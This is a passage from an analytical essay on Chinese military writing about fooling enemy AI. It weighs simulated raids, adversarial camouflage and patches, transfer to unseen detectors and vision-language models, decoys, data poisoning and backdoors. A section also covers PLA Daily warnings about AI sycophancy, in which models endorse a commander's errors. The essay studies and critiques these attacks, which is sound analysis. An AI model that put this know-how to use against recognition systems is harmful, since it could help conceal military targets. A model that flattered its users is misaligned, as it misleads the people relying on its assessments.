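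The two mission times measure different things, because the first ends when the target is destroyed and the second when Blue gives up. Chen does not specify whose munitions and aircraft the table counts. Since Red escaped heavy losses, most of the four aircraft were presumably Blue's. The drone was lost because it had to fly so close, which suggests that a disguise can also draw reconnaissance aircraft into the defender's fire by shortening the range at which sensors can identify a target.

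### Delay as a measurable aim

Kang and Li, the PLA writers who made the case for counter-AI operations in 2025, wanted to slow the enemy's decisions but did not specify how much delay would count as success. Chen's version gives the attacker a target in minutes. Suppose a mobile missile launcher stays at a firing site for 20 minutes, and the enemy normally needs six minutes to find and destroy it. A disguise that adds more than 14 minutes saves the launcher, even if the enemy's software eventually identifies it correctly. The 18-minute delay in the simulation would be enough. A planner could compare that delay with the cost of paint, and with what smoke or a second launcher would achieve for the same money.

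An airfield is a poor test of whether delay can break a kill chain, because an airfield cannot move. The U.S. Air Force typically uses preplanned missions against fixed targets, so a real attacker would probably have the coordinates of the runway and the main buildings before taking off. Delay would still matter for targets on the airfield that can move, such as parked aircraft.

### What the simulation assumes

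Chen's simulation shows what might follow if the attack worked, but Chen did not test the attack on a recognition model. The simulation used a coefficient for how fully Blue's reconnaissance could detect and identify the target, set to 1 for the plain airfield and to a random value between 0.1 and 0.9 for the disguised one. Camouflage netting or smoke that lowered the coefficient by the same amount would have had the same effect in the simulation, and would also have hidden the airfield from people. Chen cites laboratory work on physical attacks, and research in which the US Army took part, but does not derive the coefficient's range from any of it.

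The range is also very wide. At 0.9 the airfield would be nearly as easy to identify as before, and at 0.1 it would be almost hidden. Chen gives one set of results for each version of the raid and does not report the value that came up or the number of runs, so a reader cannot tell whether 31 minutes was typical. Chen lists no limitations of the simulation and concludes that it verifies a "lethal impact" on combat missions.

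The assumed average delay of 358 seconds is demanding. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett et al., RAND, 2022) considered a pattern that fools the software in 99 per cent of video frames. At 30 frames a second, the software would still identify the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds if errors in different frames are independent. On the same assumption, a pattern that delayed the first correct identification by an average of 358 seconds could fail in only about one frame in 10,700. The true requirement is less severe, because neighbouring frames look alike and errors tend to come in runs. But the pattern would still have to keep working for six minutes as the moving drone's angle and distance change.

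### Analysts, other sensors and retraining

In the simulated raid, no human analyst examines the drone's pictures. An analyst would probably recognise an airfield whatever was painted on its hangars. Blue also relies on a single drone, and Chen's account of the second run gives the satellites no role.

Chen supplied some of what was missing a year later. Chen and Chu (2023), in *Adversarial Defense in Aerial Detection*, used the same wargame to test a defence that combines an ordinary camera, an infrared sensor and synthetic-aperture radar, which builds up an image from radar echoes. Each sensor gives a probability that a target is present, and the system takes a weighted average:

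P = αP(optical) + βP(infrared) + γP(radar), with α + β + γ = 1

The weights change with the weather, so thick cloud reduces the camera's weight. If P reaches 45 per cent, a human operator checks the images. Otherwise the system treats the area as empty. In the first of ten runs the camera gave 41 per cent, the infrared sensor 39 and the radar 55. With weights of 0.256, 0.363 and 0.381, P came to 45.6 per cent, just enough to alert the operator, although two of the sensors would have missed the target on their own. Over all ten runs the camera found the target five times, the infrared sensor six, the radar eight and the combined system nine.

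These figures are weak evidence for the defence. Chen and Chu again assumed the strength of the attack, drawing each sensor's probability at random from a range they had chosen, and they assumed that the human check would work well. The result also depends on the threshold, because five of the combined system's nine successes exceeded the 45 per cent threshold by less than two points. At 47 per cent, the combined system would have four successes and the radar alone seven. A weighted average cannot be higher than its best component, so this kind of fusion helps mainly when nobody knows beforehand which sensor the enemy has fooled.

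Zhang and colleagues studied a similar contest, in which Red hides a valuable object from Blue's cameras, radar and signals intelligence. They concluded that attacks meant to hide objects are less dangerous to the American military than academic research implies. A printed pattern that fools a camera will not fool a radar or a radio receiver, and Red would have to deceive all of them at once. They also expected a pattern to work only until Blue discovered it, since Blue could then train its model on that example. They estimated that developing countermeasures would take days to weeks, and updating the software would take hours. Defenders can also train against such attacks in advance. *PBCAT* (2025) presents a training method that improved detection accuracy by 29.7 per cent over earlier defences against one recent attack.

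Discovering the attack may take the most time. An analyst will check a false alarm but has no prompt to look for a hidden object, because in both the 2023 simulation and the RAND scenario people review only what the software has flagged. Blue's commander in Chen's raid noticed that something was wrong because he already knew a target was there. If he hadn't known, the drone would have reported an empty area and flown home. Red would then have gained more than a delay, but there would have been no detection time to enter in the formula.

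Chen and Chu have since become more cautious about the attacks. In a review of the field, *On the adversarial robustness of aerial detection* (2024), they write that most studies use simulated or idealised attacks, and that getting an attack to transfer between sensors and models remains a significant obstacle. They planned to collect better data by flying aircraft with several kinds of sensor over real ground targets.

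Chen and Chu warn in the review that human checking, which protects against deception, makes the whole process much slower. If an analyst needs 30 seconds per image, going through 1,000 images would take more than eight hours, while checking only the 20 that the software flags would take ten minutes. If the commander stopped trusting the software and had the analyst also check a tenth of the 980 images it didn't flag, that would add 49 minutes. An enemy who prompted this by painting only a few vehicles, or merely by persuading the commander that he might have, would cause a longer delay than the one in Chen's simulation.

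## The Chinese warning that the PLA's own AI is as easy to fool

PLA analysts would face the same choice between speed and careful checking if an enemy painted its vehicles. Chinese officers had raised such problems in print long before Kang and Li proposed attacking American AI. In February 2020, *PLA Daily* published both Li and Zhao's article on supremacy of intelligence and one by Luo Fengqi on the shortcomings of military AI. According to Pollpeter and Kerrigan, Luo pointed to corrupted data, disguise and the inflexibility of AI systems. Five years later, PLA writers proposed exploiting the same weaknesses in an opponent's AI.

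Both sides build neural networks by similar methods, so a flaw that the PLA can exploit in American software probably exists in its own. The PLA therefore has reason to be cautious in deciding how much to rely on AI, since it can't stop an enemy from trying to deceive the systems it fields. If its air defences mistook decoys for the main attack, it could lose more than it had gained by fooling American drones.

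In their May 2020 column warning of poisoned data, Xu Zhidong and Yang Lei gave another reason to doubt that military AI would be reliable. Several sides would have AI systems on the same battlefield, which would make an already complex and fast-changing environment harder to interpret. They expected the systems to interpret it in conflicting ways, making the systems more fragile and accidents more likely. Laboratory tests of a drone's recogniser on thousands of stored pictures can't reproduce an enemy who watches the drone and changes his behaviour in response.

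### A shortage of combat data

The broadest evidence that Chinese specialists share these doubts is Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Bresnick searched a large Chinese database for articles from 2020 to 2022 that mentioned AI or machine learning together with weapons, deterrence or strategic stability. Of the 130 relevant articles, 59 discussed obstacles to developing or using military AI. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of the 59, defence-industry staff 16 and academics at civilian universities 12. Most of the other 11 gave no affiliation.

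Many of the 59 articles question whether AI is reliable enough for war. Some warn that neural networks trained on too little data generalise poorly and remain vulnerable to adversarial examples. Others call specialised attacks on software or hardware the Achilles' heel of AI systems.

The shortage of data may make the PLA easier to fool than its opponent. China has not fought a war in more than four decades, and some Chinese military writers doubt that exercises are large or intense enough to replace combat experience. Writers from the Dalian Naval Academy add that some military data exists only on paper. If a model is trained on tidy exercises, its training data may not include the kind of deception a real enemy would use.

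Even a war might not solve the problem, because some authors expect enemy deception to make combat data hard to label. Suppose an air-defence crew shoots down a decoy and records it as a bomber. If engineers later train a model on that record, they teach it to classify the decoy as a bomber, and the enemy has poisoned the training data without breaking into a computer.

The authors also warn that an enemy could break in and contaminate training data or tamper with algorithms, and that a larger collection of data is harder to protect. An army may not know whether an enemy is already inside its networks, which matters especially for backdoors. They say Chinese hypersonic missiles confound American radars and infrared satellites, but fear that false targets and camouflage could deceive China's own sensors in much the same way.

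Bresnick's sample shows what worries these specialists, but not how common each worry is. The other 71 articles did not discuss obstacles, and Bresnick did not count how many of the 59 raised each concern. Bresnick also treated recommendations as signs of weakness, because criticising the PLA openly can damage a career. That is a reasonable way to read cautious writers, but a writer may recommend better sensors without thinking the PLA's current ones are inadequate. Many of the writers probably had no access to the PLA's most advanced systems.

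More recent writing suggests that the concerns have lasted. Takagi (2025), a Japanese army colonel, reviewed about 370 articles on military theory that *PLA Daily* published in 2023, of which 132 discussed military AI, in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* Some writers noted that an enemy's deception and camouflage mix true and false data, which are then hard to verify. Others warned that an adversary could contaminate the data behind large language models. Takagi concluded that the PLA was "deeply aware" of AI's dangers and limitations. Even so, the most common use discussed, in 40 articles, was military decision-making, where a false picture could do great damage.

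### Commanders who trust the software too much

A sound model can still cause trouble if its users stop thinking for themselves. Defense One reports that *PLA Daily* warned in April 2025 that commanders could become dependent on technology and amplify biases in the training data. For example, if the opposing force in most exercises attacks along the same road, a model will learn to expect an attack there. A commander who accepts its forecasts may then plan more exercises around that road, reinforcing the model's bias. An enemy who learned of this could use another road without attacking the software.

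On 9 June 2026, *PLA Daily* published an article about AI that flatters its users. According to Liu's *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*, the article described models that endorse blatant errors to suit a user's preferences, and attributed the problem partly to training and human feedback. Developers commonly ask people to rate a model's answers, then train it to produce answers that score well. If people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, the model learns to agree.

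In a headquarters, such a model could distort its assessments to support a decision the commander had already made, and leave out the alternatives. The article warned of misjudgements, heavier losses and collateral damage, and called the danger far greater than in daily life.

An AI model that flatters its user would help an enemy who knows what the commander expects. In the Normandy deception that Xu and Shi retold in 2021, the Allies wanted the Germans to expect a landing at Calais. A flattering model would have given extra weight to evidence for Calais once its German user had shown that he preferred that answer. The Allies might then have needed fewer flights and bombs to maintain the belief.

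The PLA's politics could make this worse. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025) describes a system in which subordinates filter intelligence to suit their leaders. If engineers train a model on those filtered reports, its output may have the same omissions, even if nobody has rewarded it for flattery. The output would then match the staff's advice, and the commander could mistake this for independent confirmation.

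### Teaching officers to overrule a machine

Defense One describes several remedies in PLA writing. Instructors would add deception to simulations and run war games with both human and machine players, so that officers practise recognising and rejecting bad advice. Later commentary called for "cognitive consistency" between the operator and the tool. In the war games, software would imitate the enemy and quickly generate plans, while instructors noted when officers overruled a wrong algorithm and asked them why. The explanation is useful because an officer who rejects bad advice by luck may not do so again.

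Training of this kind helps only if officers can distinguish good advice from bad. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations and 90 are right. An officer rejects six of the ten mistakes and nine of the 90 good recommendations. If his own choice is right whenever he rejects a mistake and wrong whenever he rejects a good recommendation, he makes 87 right decisions, three fewer than if he had followed every recommendation. Now suppose that enemy deception leaves only 60 of the recommendations right. With the same skill, the officer rejects 24 of the 40 mistakes and six of the 60 good recommendations, so he makes 78 right decisions, 18 more than if he had followed every recommendation.

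Exercises without deception would therefore teach officers to obey the machine, because in those exercises obeying it would be the right choice. Too much deception could teach them to reject sound advice in a real war. The PLA already includes decoys in some live training. In August 2023, according to Defense One, an air force drone regiment had its pilots sort real targets from fake ones. This trains the pilots' own judgement but does not necessarily teach them when to distrust software that has sorted the targets for them.

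Letting an officer overrule the machine also does little to protect against flattery, because a flattering model gives him no advice he wants to reject. He would instead have to ask for the best case against his own plan, or get an assessment from staff who don't know which plan he prefers.

The PLA has also introduced rules for how units collect, label and track data. Defense One says this data feeds into training scenarios, reviews after exercises and performance scores. Good tracking would help engineers find and retrain every model trained on a corrupted batch of data. However, tying the data to performance scores may tempt units to record the results their superiors want.

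The specialists in Bresnick's sample suggest further technical measures, including "zero-trust" networks, which check every user and device instead of assuming that those inside are safe. Some recommend blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter afterwards, although it would also preserve any false entries. Others propose enlarging small datasets with simulated data. This could give a model more practice against known decoys, but not against tricks that the simulation's designers have not thought of.

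They also want standard tests for AI weapons, first of individual components and then of whole systems. One drone that mistakes a decoy for a tank wastes a missile, but if it shares the mistake with a swarm, the other drones may fire too. The authors admit that no army can test a weapon in every situation it might face.

The last safeguard is human authority over the use of force. In 2024 Lieutenant General He Lei called for tight limits on AI in war and said that people must keep the power to make life-and-death decisions. However, some PLA writers want to give machines more authority at the lowest level of command, where decisions are fastest. Iida (2022), in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, describes a 2019 article by Yuan Yun and colleagues at the Academy of Military Science, who argued that AI should have command authority in air defence, missile defence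 and network defence because people react too slowly. They wanted people to make strategic decisions and to keep direct command of operations that were politically sensitive or took place in complex environments.

The exception for complex environments is hard to apply against a deceptive enemy, because a good deception makes the situation look simple. The enemy might, for instance, present the software with what looks like an ordinary formation of bombers, and officers would see no reason to take back control until the missiles had launched. Xu and Yang also worried that the shorter time for decisions would encourage pre-emption.

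Planners can also set limits in advance. Dahm (2020), in *Chinese Debates on the Military Utility of Artificial Intelligence*, writes that the PLA believes it can build command and control into a system's design and operational plans to guard against human and machine errors. A rule that a drone may never fire outside a certain area would limit the damage from deception even if the drone misidentified its target, unless the enemy had also deceived it about its own position. Inside the area, the drone could still attack the wrong vehicle.

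### Attacking first and depending less

Advocates of counter-AI warfare do not seem to have published a direct answer to these warnings, but two ideas in PLA writing could form one. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found writers who saw an advantage in striking first and writers who thought human ingenuity could defeat AI weapons. Together these ideas suggest that a weakness both sides share favours whichever side exploits it first or depends less on AI.

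A calculation shows how well this reply works. Suppose AI gains an army ten points when it is right and loses it 30 when it is wrong. If it is wrong 5 per cent of the time, its average value is eight points (0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 30). If an enemy's deception raises the error rate to 35 per cent, the value falls to minus four. Halving the PLA's reliance on AI halves both its gains and its losses. The table gives the PLA's lead, in points, over an opponent that relies fully on AI.

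| The PLA's reliance on AI | No attacks | Only the opponent's AI attacked | Only the PLA's AI attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the opponent's | 0 | 12 | −12 | 0 |
| Half the opponent's | −4 | 8 | −10 | 2 |

With these figures, attacking the opponent's AI improves the PLA's position by 12 points in every case. The warnings about Chinese AI are therefore a reason for the PLA to protect its own AI or use less of it, not to leave American AI alone. Halving its reliance on AI gains the PLA two points if an enemy successfully attacks that AI and loses it four if not, so cutting back makes sense only if the PLA expects such attacks to succeed more than two-thirds of the time.

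Attacking first gives a large advantage only until the opponent responds. Fooling an enemy's drones, unlike destroying his missiles, doesn't stop him from responding in kind, because he still has his own paint, decoys and jammers. The first attack may also reveal the trick. If countermeasures take days to weeks, as the RAND study estimated, surprise might last long enough to get an invasion fleet across the Taiwan Strait but not to win a long war.

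The claim that the PLA would depend less on AI conflicts with what its leaders and writers want. Kang and Li themselves urged it to adopt AI as well as attack the enemy's. PLA Daily's article on counter-unmanned operations warned that the side that fell behind in intelligentized thinking, methods and equipment would be at a disadvantage. In July 2026, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, Xi Jinping called for wider military use of AI and autonomous technology. The site also describes an article in *China Military Science* by Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University and wants AI to automate decisions in real time. PLA Daily's *浅析AI赋能机理* (2026), published in November, says that understanding how AI strengthens operations is key to gaining an advantage. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, doubts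 that the newspaper can still keep its promise that AI will not replace commanders.

In 2020, Xu and Yang described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which great powers adopt AI before it is robust or predictable because none dares to fall behind. Takagi found a more hopeful reason for adopting AI in the 2023 articles. One article compared the problems of conventional war to the horse manure that filled London's streets in the early twentieth century and stopped mattering once cars replaced horses. The comparison does not apply to deception, because cars removed the source of the manure, while more military AI gives an enemy more systems to deceive.

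Most of the specialists in Bresnick's sample thought the United States was ahead of China in military AI. If they are right, the PLA may still depend less on AI than the United States does, and so have less to lose from attacks on it. The PLA would lose that advantage as it caught up.

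## Whether the attacks would work on a system the attacker cannot inspect

Kang and Li's plan, Chen's simulated air raid and the Chinese warnings about the PLA's own AI all assume that an army can fool a model it has never examined. In a war the PLA would rarely have an American recogniser to experiment on, so patterns it developed against another model would have to fool the American one too. The patterns would also have to work when printed and seen in different weather and from different distances and angles, fool any other sensors in use, and keep working after the enemy retrained its software.

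An attacker who cannot inspect a system cannot easily rely on trial and error instead. *Robust Physical Adversarial Camouflages for Image Classifiers* (Duan, He and colleagues, 2024) sets aside attacks that work by querying the target model, because they need a great many queries, which an attacker can seldom make freely. Against an armed drone, an attacker could lose a vehicle with each query.

### Two Chinese studies

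Six of the 2024 study's eight authors listed army universities as their affiliations. The study's method, Adv-Camou, covers a vehicle's whole body with one computed pattern, because a flat patch loses much of its effect when a camera sees it from the side. The team designed the patterns on four publicly available classifiers, aiming to make classifiers label a jeep as a tractor or a traffic light.

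| Test of Adv-Camou | Knowledge of the target model | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated street, Inception-v3 classifier | White-box | 30.0 to 89.2% |
| Simulated street, three unseen classifiers | Black-box | 5.8 to 86.7% |
| 100 images sent to the Clarifai service | Black-box | 42% |
| 2,126 video frames of a 3D-printed car | White-box | about 66% |

None of these tests was both physical and black-box. The team could not inspect the model behind Clarifai, a commercial service, but they tested it with image files, not a physical object. For the physical test, they put the 3D-printed car on a turntable, filmed it with a phone and ran the frames through Inception-v3, one of the four classifiers they had used to design the pattern. An attack using a real painted vehicle against an unknown model would face both difficulties, so its success rate would probably be lower than either headline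 figure.

The simulated results also varied widely. On one unseen classifier, the tractor pattern worked on 71.7 per cent of images in bright light and 15.8 per cent in dim light. The traffic-light pattern usually did worse than the tractor pattern. The team attributed this to wheels, which both jeeps and tractors have. However, the team counted an attack as a success only if the classifier gave the chosen label. Some of the 58 images that failed on Clarifai may still have received a wrong label, which would count as a success in an untargeted attack.

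The second study, *Adversarial Patch Attack Based Camouflage And Deception Method* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025), comes from the China Academy of Launch Vehicle Technology, which develops rockets. Its openly military purpose is to protect valuable targets from AI reconnaissance. The team trained two classifiers, based on the standard networks VGG-16 and ResNet-50, on images from a contest that the National University of Defense Technology helped to organise. The 20 classes include early-warning aircraft, main battle tanks, howitzers and amphibious assault ships, and the patches were meant to make the classifiers label all of them as civilian cars.

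Before the attack, the two classifiers together labelled 95.7 per cent of the images correctly. The best patch reduced this to 6.0 per cent. The team reports that 38.2 per cent passed as civilian cars, but their formula gives 42.5 per cent.

These numbers are weak evidence about an enemy's system. One of the two classifiers that judged the images was the network the team had used to build the patch, so the attacker already knew part of the target. The patch also covered up to 60 per cent of the picture at a random position, so it could cover the sky behind a tank, which a crew can't paint. The team used software to add it directly to the stored pixels. At the same strength, a patch over a tenth of the picture still cut accuracy to 42.7 per cent when the team built it on VGG-16, but only to 85.9 per cent when they built it on ResNet-50. In both cases, at most 0.3 per cent of the targets passed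 as civilian cars.

The team also tried much smaller patches on a ship detector, and the share of ships it found fell from 33.7 per cent to 16.2 per cent. This was not a demanding test, because the detector missed about two-thirds of the ships even without the patches. The team does not report printing any patches or testing them outdoors.

### Transfer from one model to another

At RAND, Zhang and colleagues measured how much less effective an attack is when the attacker does not know the target model. Their small classifier labelled 73 per cent of test images correctly. An attacker with full knowledge of the model reduced this to 8 per cent, and one who had to collect their own training data and guessed the model's design wrongly reduced it to 18 per cent. The researchers thought either result was bad enough to disrupt an operation. But the images were only 32 pixels square, the attacker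 could change every pixel, and the researchers suspected that such uniform images had made the attacker's substitute model unusually similar to the target.

Attacks transfer less dependably between object detectors, which have to locate things as well as label them. In *AdvSerial* (2026), a patch built on the detector YOLO-v5 succeeded 87 per cent of the time against YOLO-v2, an older member of the same family. Patches built on YOLO models succeeded only 4 to 30 per cent of the time against Faster R-CNN, which has a different design. Patches built on D-DETR, another type of detector, fooled YOLO models about 74 per cent of the time, but patches built on YOLO models fooled D-DETR between 16 and 62 per cent of the time.

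Other studies report more success with transfer. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) describes patches that transferred between YOLO models and Faster R-CNN in both directions. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes patches built using two detectors together that also impaired detectors not used to build them. These results make transfer hard to dismiss, but they don't help a planner who doesn't know which of the tested detectors the enemy's resembles.

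The most informative test was probably one on closed commercial products. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) reproduced three published attacks that had transferred between models in physical tests. They put the printed patterns on stop signs and speed-limit signs and drove four recent cars past them in sunshine at five miles per hour. The attacks failed every time in 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and substitute model. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, against an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers.

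The two combinations that worked succeeded in all three runs, both on the stop sign and on the same car. One used an attack that had transferred only 18.9 per cent of the time in its original paper, while the attack with the highest published success rate, 89.8 per cent, failed on every car. Laboratory rates were therefore a poor guide to which product would fail. An attacker who could try several patterns and watch the results might find one that reliably defeated a particular type of drone, but if they had to choose a single pattern before the battle, it would probably be useless.

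### Models that describe pictures

Some attacks transfer well to vision-language models, a newer kind of target that answers questions about images in words. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), Jia, Qin and colleagues used five open models to make small changes to photographs so that a closed model would describe a quite different picture. In August 2026 they tried 1,000 of these images on each of five recent commercial models. On average 66.7 per cent succeeded, from 55.7 per cent on GPT-5.6 Luna to 81.2 per cent on Gemini 3.7 Flash. Another AI model judged whether each description matched the intended picture closely enough to count as a success.

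The choice of substitute model makes a large difference here too. In *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026), attacks built on one substitute averaged 47 per cent success against unseen models, while attacks built with the same method on another averaged 71 per cent.

Attacks can also become less effective as models are updated. An earlier method that Jia and colleagues used for comparison succeeded 45 per cent of the time on GPT-5.5 but only 25 to 32 per cent on the three GPT-5.6 models. Their own method's success rate fell from 70 per cent to between 56 and 61 per cent. In *DarkLLM* (2026), another older attack succeeded 65 per cent of the time on GPT-4o and 34 per cent on GPT-5-mini, and *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) also found GPT-5 models harder to fool than GPT-4.1 models. Newer models are not always safer, however, since the earlier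 method Jia and colleagues tested did slightly better on Gemini 3.7 Flash than on Gemini 3.5 Flash. An army that prepared patterns in peacetime would need to test them regularly, which it could not do on a secret model.

All these attacks alter image files, and an attacker can't alter the files inside an enemy's drone. But anyone can post altered pictures online, where the enemy's intelligence staff may collect them and sort them with a model. The results are directly relevant to that kind of deception and much less relevant to vehicles painted to fool a model.

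### Printing, height and weather

Zhang and colleagues tested their patches outdoors by driving a Jeep through desert and dense foliage while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They had full knowledge of the three target detectors, and when they inserted the patches into images digitally, detection fell almost to zero. The printed patches confused the detectors only at low altitude, because above about 100 feet (30 metres) the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The researchers estimated that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field to work at the distances from which military aircraft observe, which is too large for a moving vehicle.

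The trial was an imperfect test because none of the detectors had a class for Jeeps and two were not designed for deserts. But the limit on height comes largely from optics. Any detail smaller than a pixel is lost, and the attacker doesn't choose the enemy's camera or altitude.

An attacker who knows the detector can do better at close range. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) printed a patch about 1.2 by 0.8 metres for a car's roof. Outdoors, it reduced the detector's confidence that an object was present to between 20 and 34 per cent of normal. Strips laid around the car had worked better than the roof patch in digital tests, so a designer who relied on those tests would have picked the wrong layout. Simulating bad weather during design did not reliably improve the patch.

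Any large sticker can confuse a detector, whatever its pattern, so Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, compared each roof decal with a control of the same size. They used only colours that their printer could reproduce and details that a camera could see from altitude. In simulation, the pattern added no more than 2.6 percentage points to the success rate against any of four detectors, but it added 12 points against one model that labels an image pixel by pixel. A physical trial detected no transfer, but it was too small to rule out the 12.1 per cent success rate that the simulation had predicted, since it could exclude only rates above 13.3 per cent. Shrestha and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which patches on and near real cars worked against an overhead detector.

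Researchers often call tests "real-world" even when they leave out conditions found in the field. The real-world tests in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used 1:24 scale model cars, which are easy to light and photograph from every side but do not collect mud as vehicles in the field do. *VFACamou* (2026), a study of camouflage for soldiers under drone surveillance, criticises most earlier work for neglecting changes in scale, viewpoint and light. It also points out that many adversarial patterns are conspicuous to people, so a soldier wearing one might evade the detection software but still be noticed by the drone's operator.

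### Five looks in a row

A high success rate falls quickly if the enemy looks more than once. Suppose a pattern fools each look with probability 0.66, as in the test with the 3D-printed car, and the looks are independent. The probability that it fools five in a row is

0.66 × 0.66 × 0.66 × 0.66 × 0.66 ≈ 0.125

or about 12.5 per cent. At Adv-Camou's 42 per cent against Clarifai, it would be 1.3 per cent.

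Neighbouring frames are similar, so real looks are not independent, and this makes the pattern more likely to fool all five. Suppose conditions favour the pattern two-thirds of the time, and it fools 90 per cent of looks in those conditions and 18 per cent in others. The average is still 66 per cent, but if conditions stay the same throughout the five looks, the pattern fools all five 39 per cent of the time. If the five looks are so alike that they amount to one, it fools all five 66 per cent of the time.

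The defender can lower the figure further by looking from different angles. If a pattern always fails from one side, a drone that flies a full circle will detect the vehicle even if the pattern works in most frames. Duan and colleagues filmed full circles, and the pattern worked in between 58 and 72 per cent of the frames in each video. They do not report whether the failures were scattered or came from particular angles, which matters more than the average to a crew under a circling drone.

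The calculation also assumes that one correct look is enough to reveal the vehicle. If the software needed three correct looks out of five before reporting anything, the pattern would succeed 78 per cent of the time, even if the looks were independent.

Driving software differs greatly in how it combines successive observations of an object. Three of the four cars that Wang and colleagues tested kept a sign in memory for a full minute after detecting it for one second, so an attacker who wanted to hide the sign had to make the car miss it every time. Zhang and colleagues describe the opposite design in an experimental Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Its software reclassified her at least six times in 5.6 seconds and discarded its record of her movement each time. An attacker might only need a pattern that makes such software keep changing an object's label.

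### Several sensors and retraining

Adversarial attacks can work against more than one type of sensor, although Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they were limited to one. According to the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), researchers had already shown in 2021 that 3D-printed objects could go undetected by every system they tested that combined a camera with LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses. A 2024 study used a single object against camera, LiDAR and radar together. *MEC-Patch* (2026) presents a patch meant to fool visible-light and infrared detectors at the same time.

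*Agent-OBJ* (2026) acknowledges that combining sensors still makes an attack harder, although its adversarial objects transferred between different driving systems. The researchers designed the objects using confidence scores from the detectors they were attacking, and an enemy would not supply those scores. These experiments also tested only sensors that respond to an object's surface or shape, mostly on cars at short range, so they don't show that one object could deceive a radio receiver as well.

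Whether a pattern still works after retraining depends on what data the defender uses. Zhang and colleagues simulated small metal reflectors on vehicles in radar images, which cut a recogniser's score for finding and identifying the vehicles from 57 to 32 out of 100. After they retrained it on images with reflectors, it scored 56. An ordinary software update may help much less. *Beyond Crash* (2026) tested patches designed to misdirect one self-driving model on a second model with a different architecture. They worked about as well on the second model, even after it had been trained further on ordinary driving data, though both models used the same type of network to extract features from images. If an army adapts a well-known public model, an old attack might therefore keep working through several updates, until someone notices it and trains the model against it.

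Yang and colleagues added 1,200 attacked images to their classifiers' training data as a defence. They don't compare results with and without those images, so it isn't clear how much the defence helped.

### Poisoning and ordinary decoys

Poisoning largely avoids the transfer problem because it corrupts the enemy's own model, but the attacker needs access long before the battle. Suppose an attacker has a 5 per cent chance of planting a backdoor that reaches the fielded model, and the trigger then works on 95 per cent of looks. The trigger would fool all five of five independent looks 77 per cent of the time, so the overall chance of success is about 4 per cent. That is worse than the 12.5 per cent for camouflage, but if the backdoor is there, it may hide nearly every vehicle that carries the trigger. If it isn't, the trigger hides none of them, and the attacker can't easily find out which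 is the case without showing the trigger to the enemy.

An attacker can plant false pictures on the internet without breaking into the enemy's networks, but can't make the enemy use them. An attacker with access to those networks could change images directly and would not need paint. Zhang and colleagues point out that such an attacker could also launch more destructive attacks.

Crude methods need the least knowledge. In RAND's tests on software that identifies speakers by voice, the attacker needed detailed knowledge of a model to compute adversarial noise but almost none to produce plain static. The adversarial noise reduced accuracy from 82 to 70 per cent, the static reduced it to 56, and a small change to the recording's sampling rate reduced it to 32. The comparison is a little unfair to the adversarial method, which was meant for software that transcribes speech.

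Decoys have another advantage, which Wang and colleagues worked out for false traffic signs. If the software remembers what it detects, an attacker who wants to hide something has to fool every look, while one who wants to show something false has to fool only one. For m independent looks, each fooled with probability x, the chances are:

hiding: xᵐ

false appearance: 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

If an attack has a 66 per cent chance of fooling the system on each of five looks, hiding an object, which must work every time, succeeds 12.5 per cent of the time, while making a false object appear, which must work only once, succeeds 99.5 per cent of the time. Even a poor decoy that fools the system on one look in five would be reported 67 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues applied a similar calculation to one published method and six models that the method had not used. They estimated a 12.4 per cent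 success rate for hiding a stop sign and 64.2 per cent for making a false one appear.

RAND's sceptical findings do not cover decoys, which Zhang and colleagues left for later work. They expected that false alarms could waste the enemy analysts' time, though each exposed decoy would also help the enemy retrain its model. A good dummy launcher might fool the analysts as well as the software, unlike a pattern that works only on software.

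## Whether the writing describes a real programme, and whether it is peculiar to China

Chinese troops have practised using decoys more visibly than any other part of counter-AI warfare. Foreign analysts disagree about whether the articles reflect anything more, such as engineers working to fool the models in American systems, or a unit that would use their results.

### A playbook or an aspiration

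In their November 2025 Defense One article, Singer and Graham think the PLA is already putting its "counter-AI playbook" into action. They write that it teaches troops "to fight the model as much as the soldier", treats an adversary's AI as a set of targets and "assigns work to hit each part". They warn of a growing "deception gap", in which the United States and its partners fall behind because they have not mastered the same tools. Most of their remedies are defensive, such as protecting training data, making tests tougher and using decoys in every major exercise.

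The summary's remark about assigned work goes further than the column itself. Kang and Li were writing a signed newspaper article, in which they could recommend tasks but not assign them.

Other analysts have been more cautious about what such articles prove. Bassler and Noon (2021), in *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, wrote that the PLA had no definition of intelligentization and no formal plan for it. They called the theorists' writings "not authoritative" but saw agreement on several themes.

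Takagi sorted the PLA Daily articles of 2023 by how their writers wanted to use AI. Forty dealt with decision-making, 27 with unmanned weapons, 14 with influencing what people think and feel, and ten with understanding the battlefield. Attacking an enemy's AI was not one of the categories. This is weak evidence that PLA writers were uninterested, because Takagi was asking how the PLA would use AI, and an article on hiding tanks from an enemy's AI might not have fitted any category.

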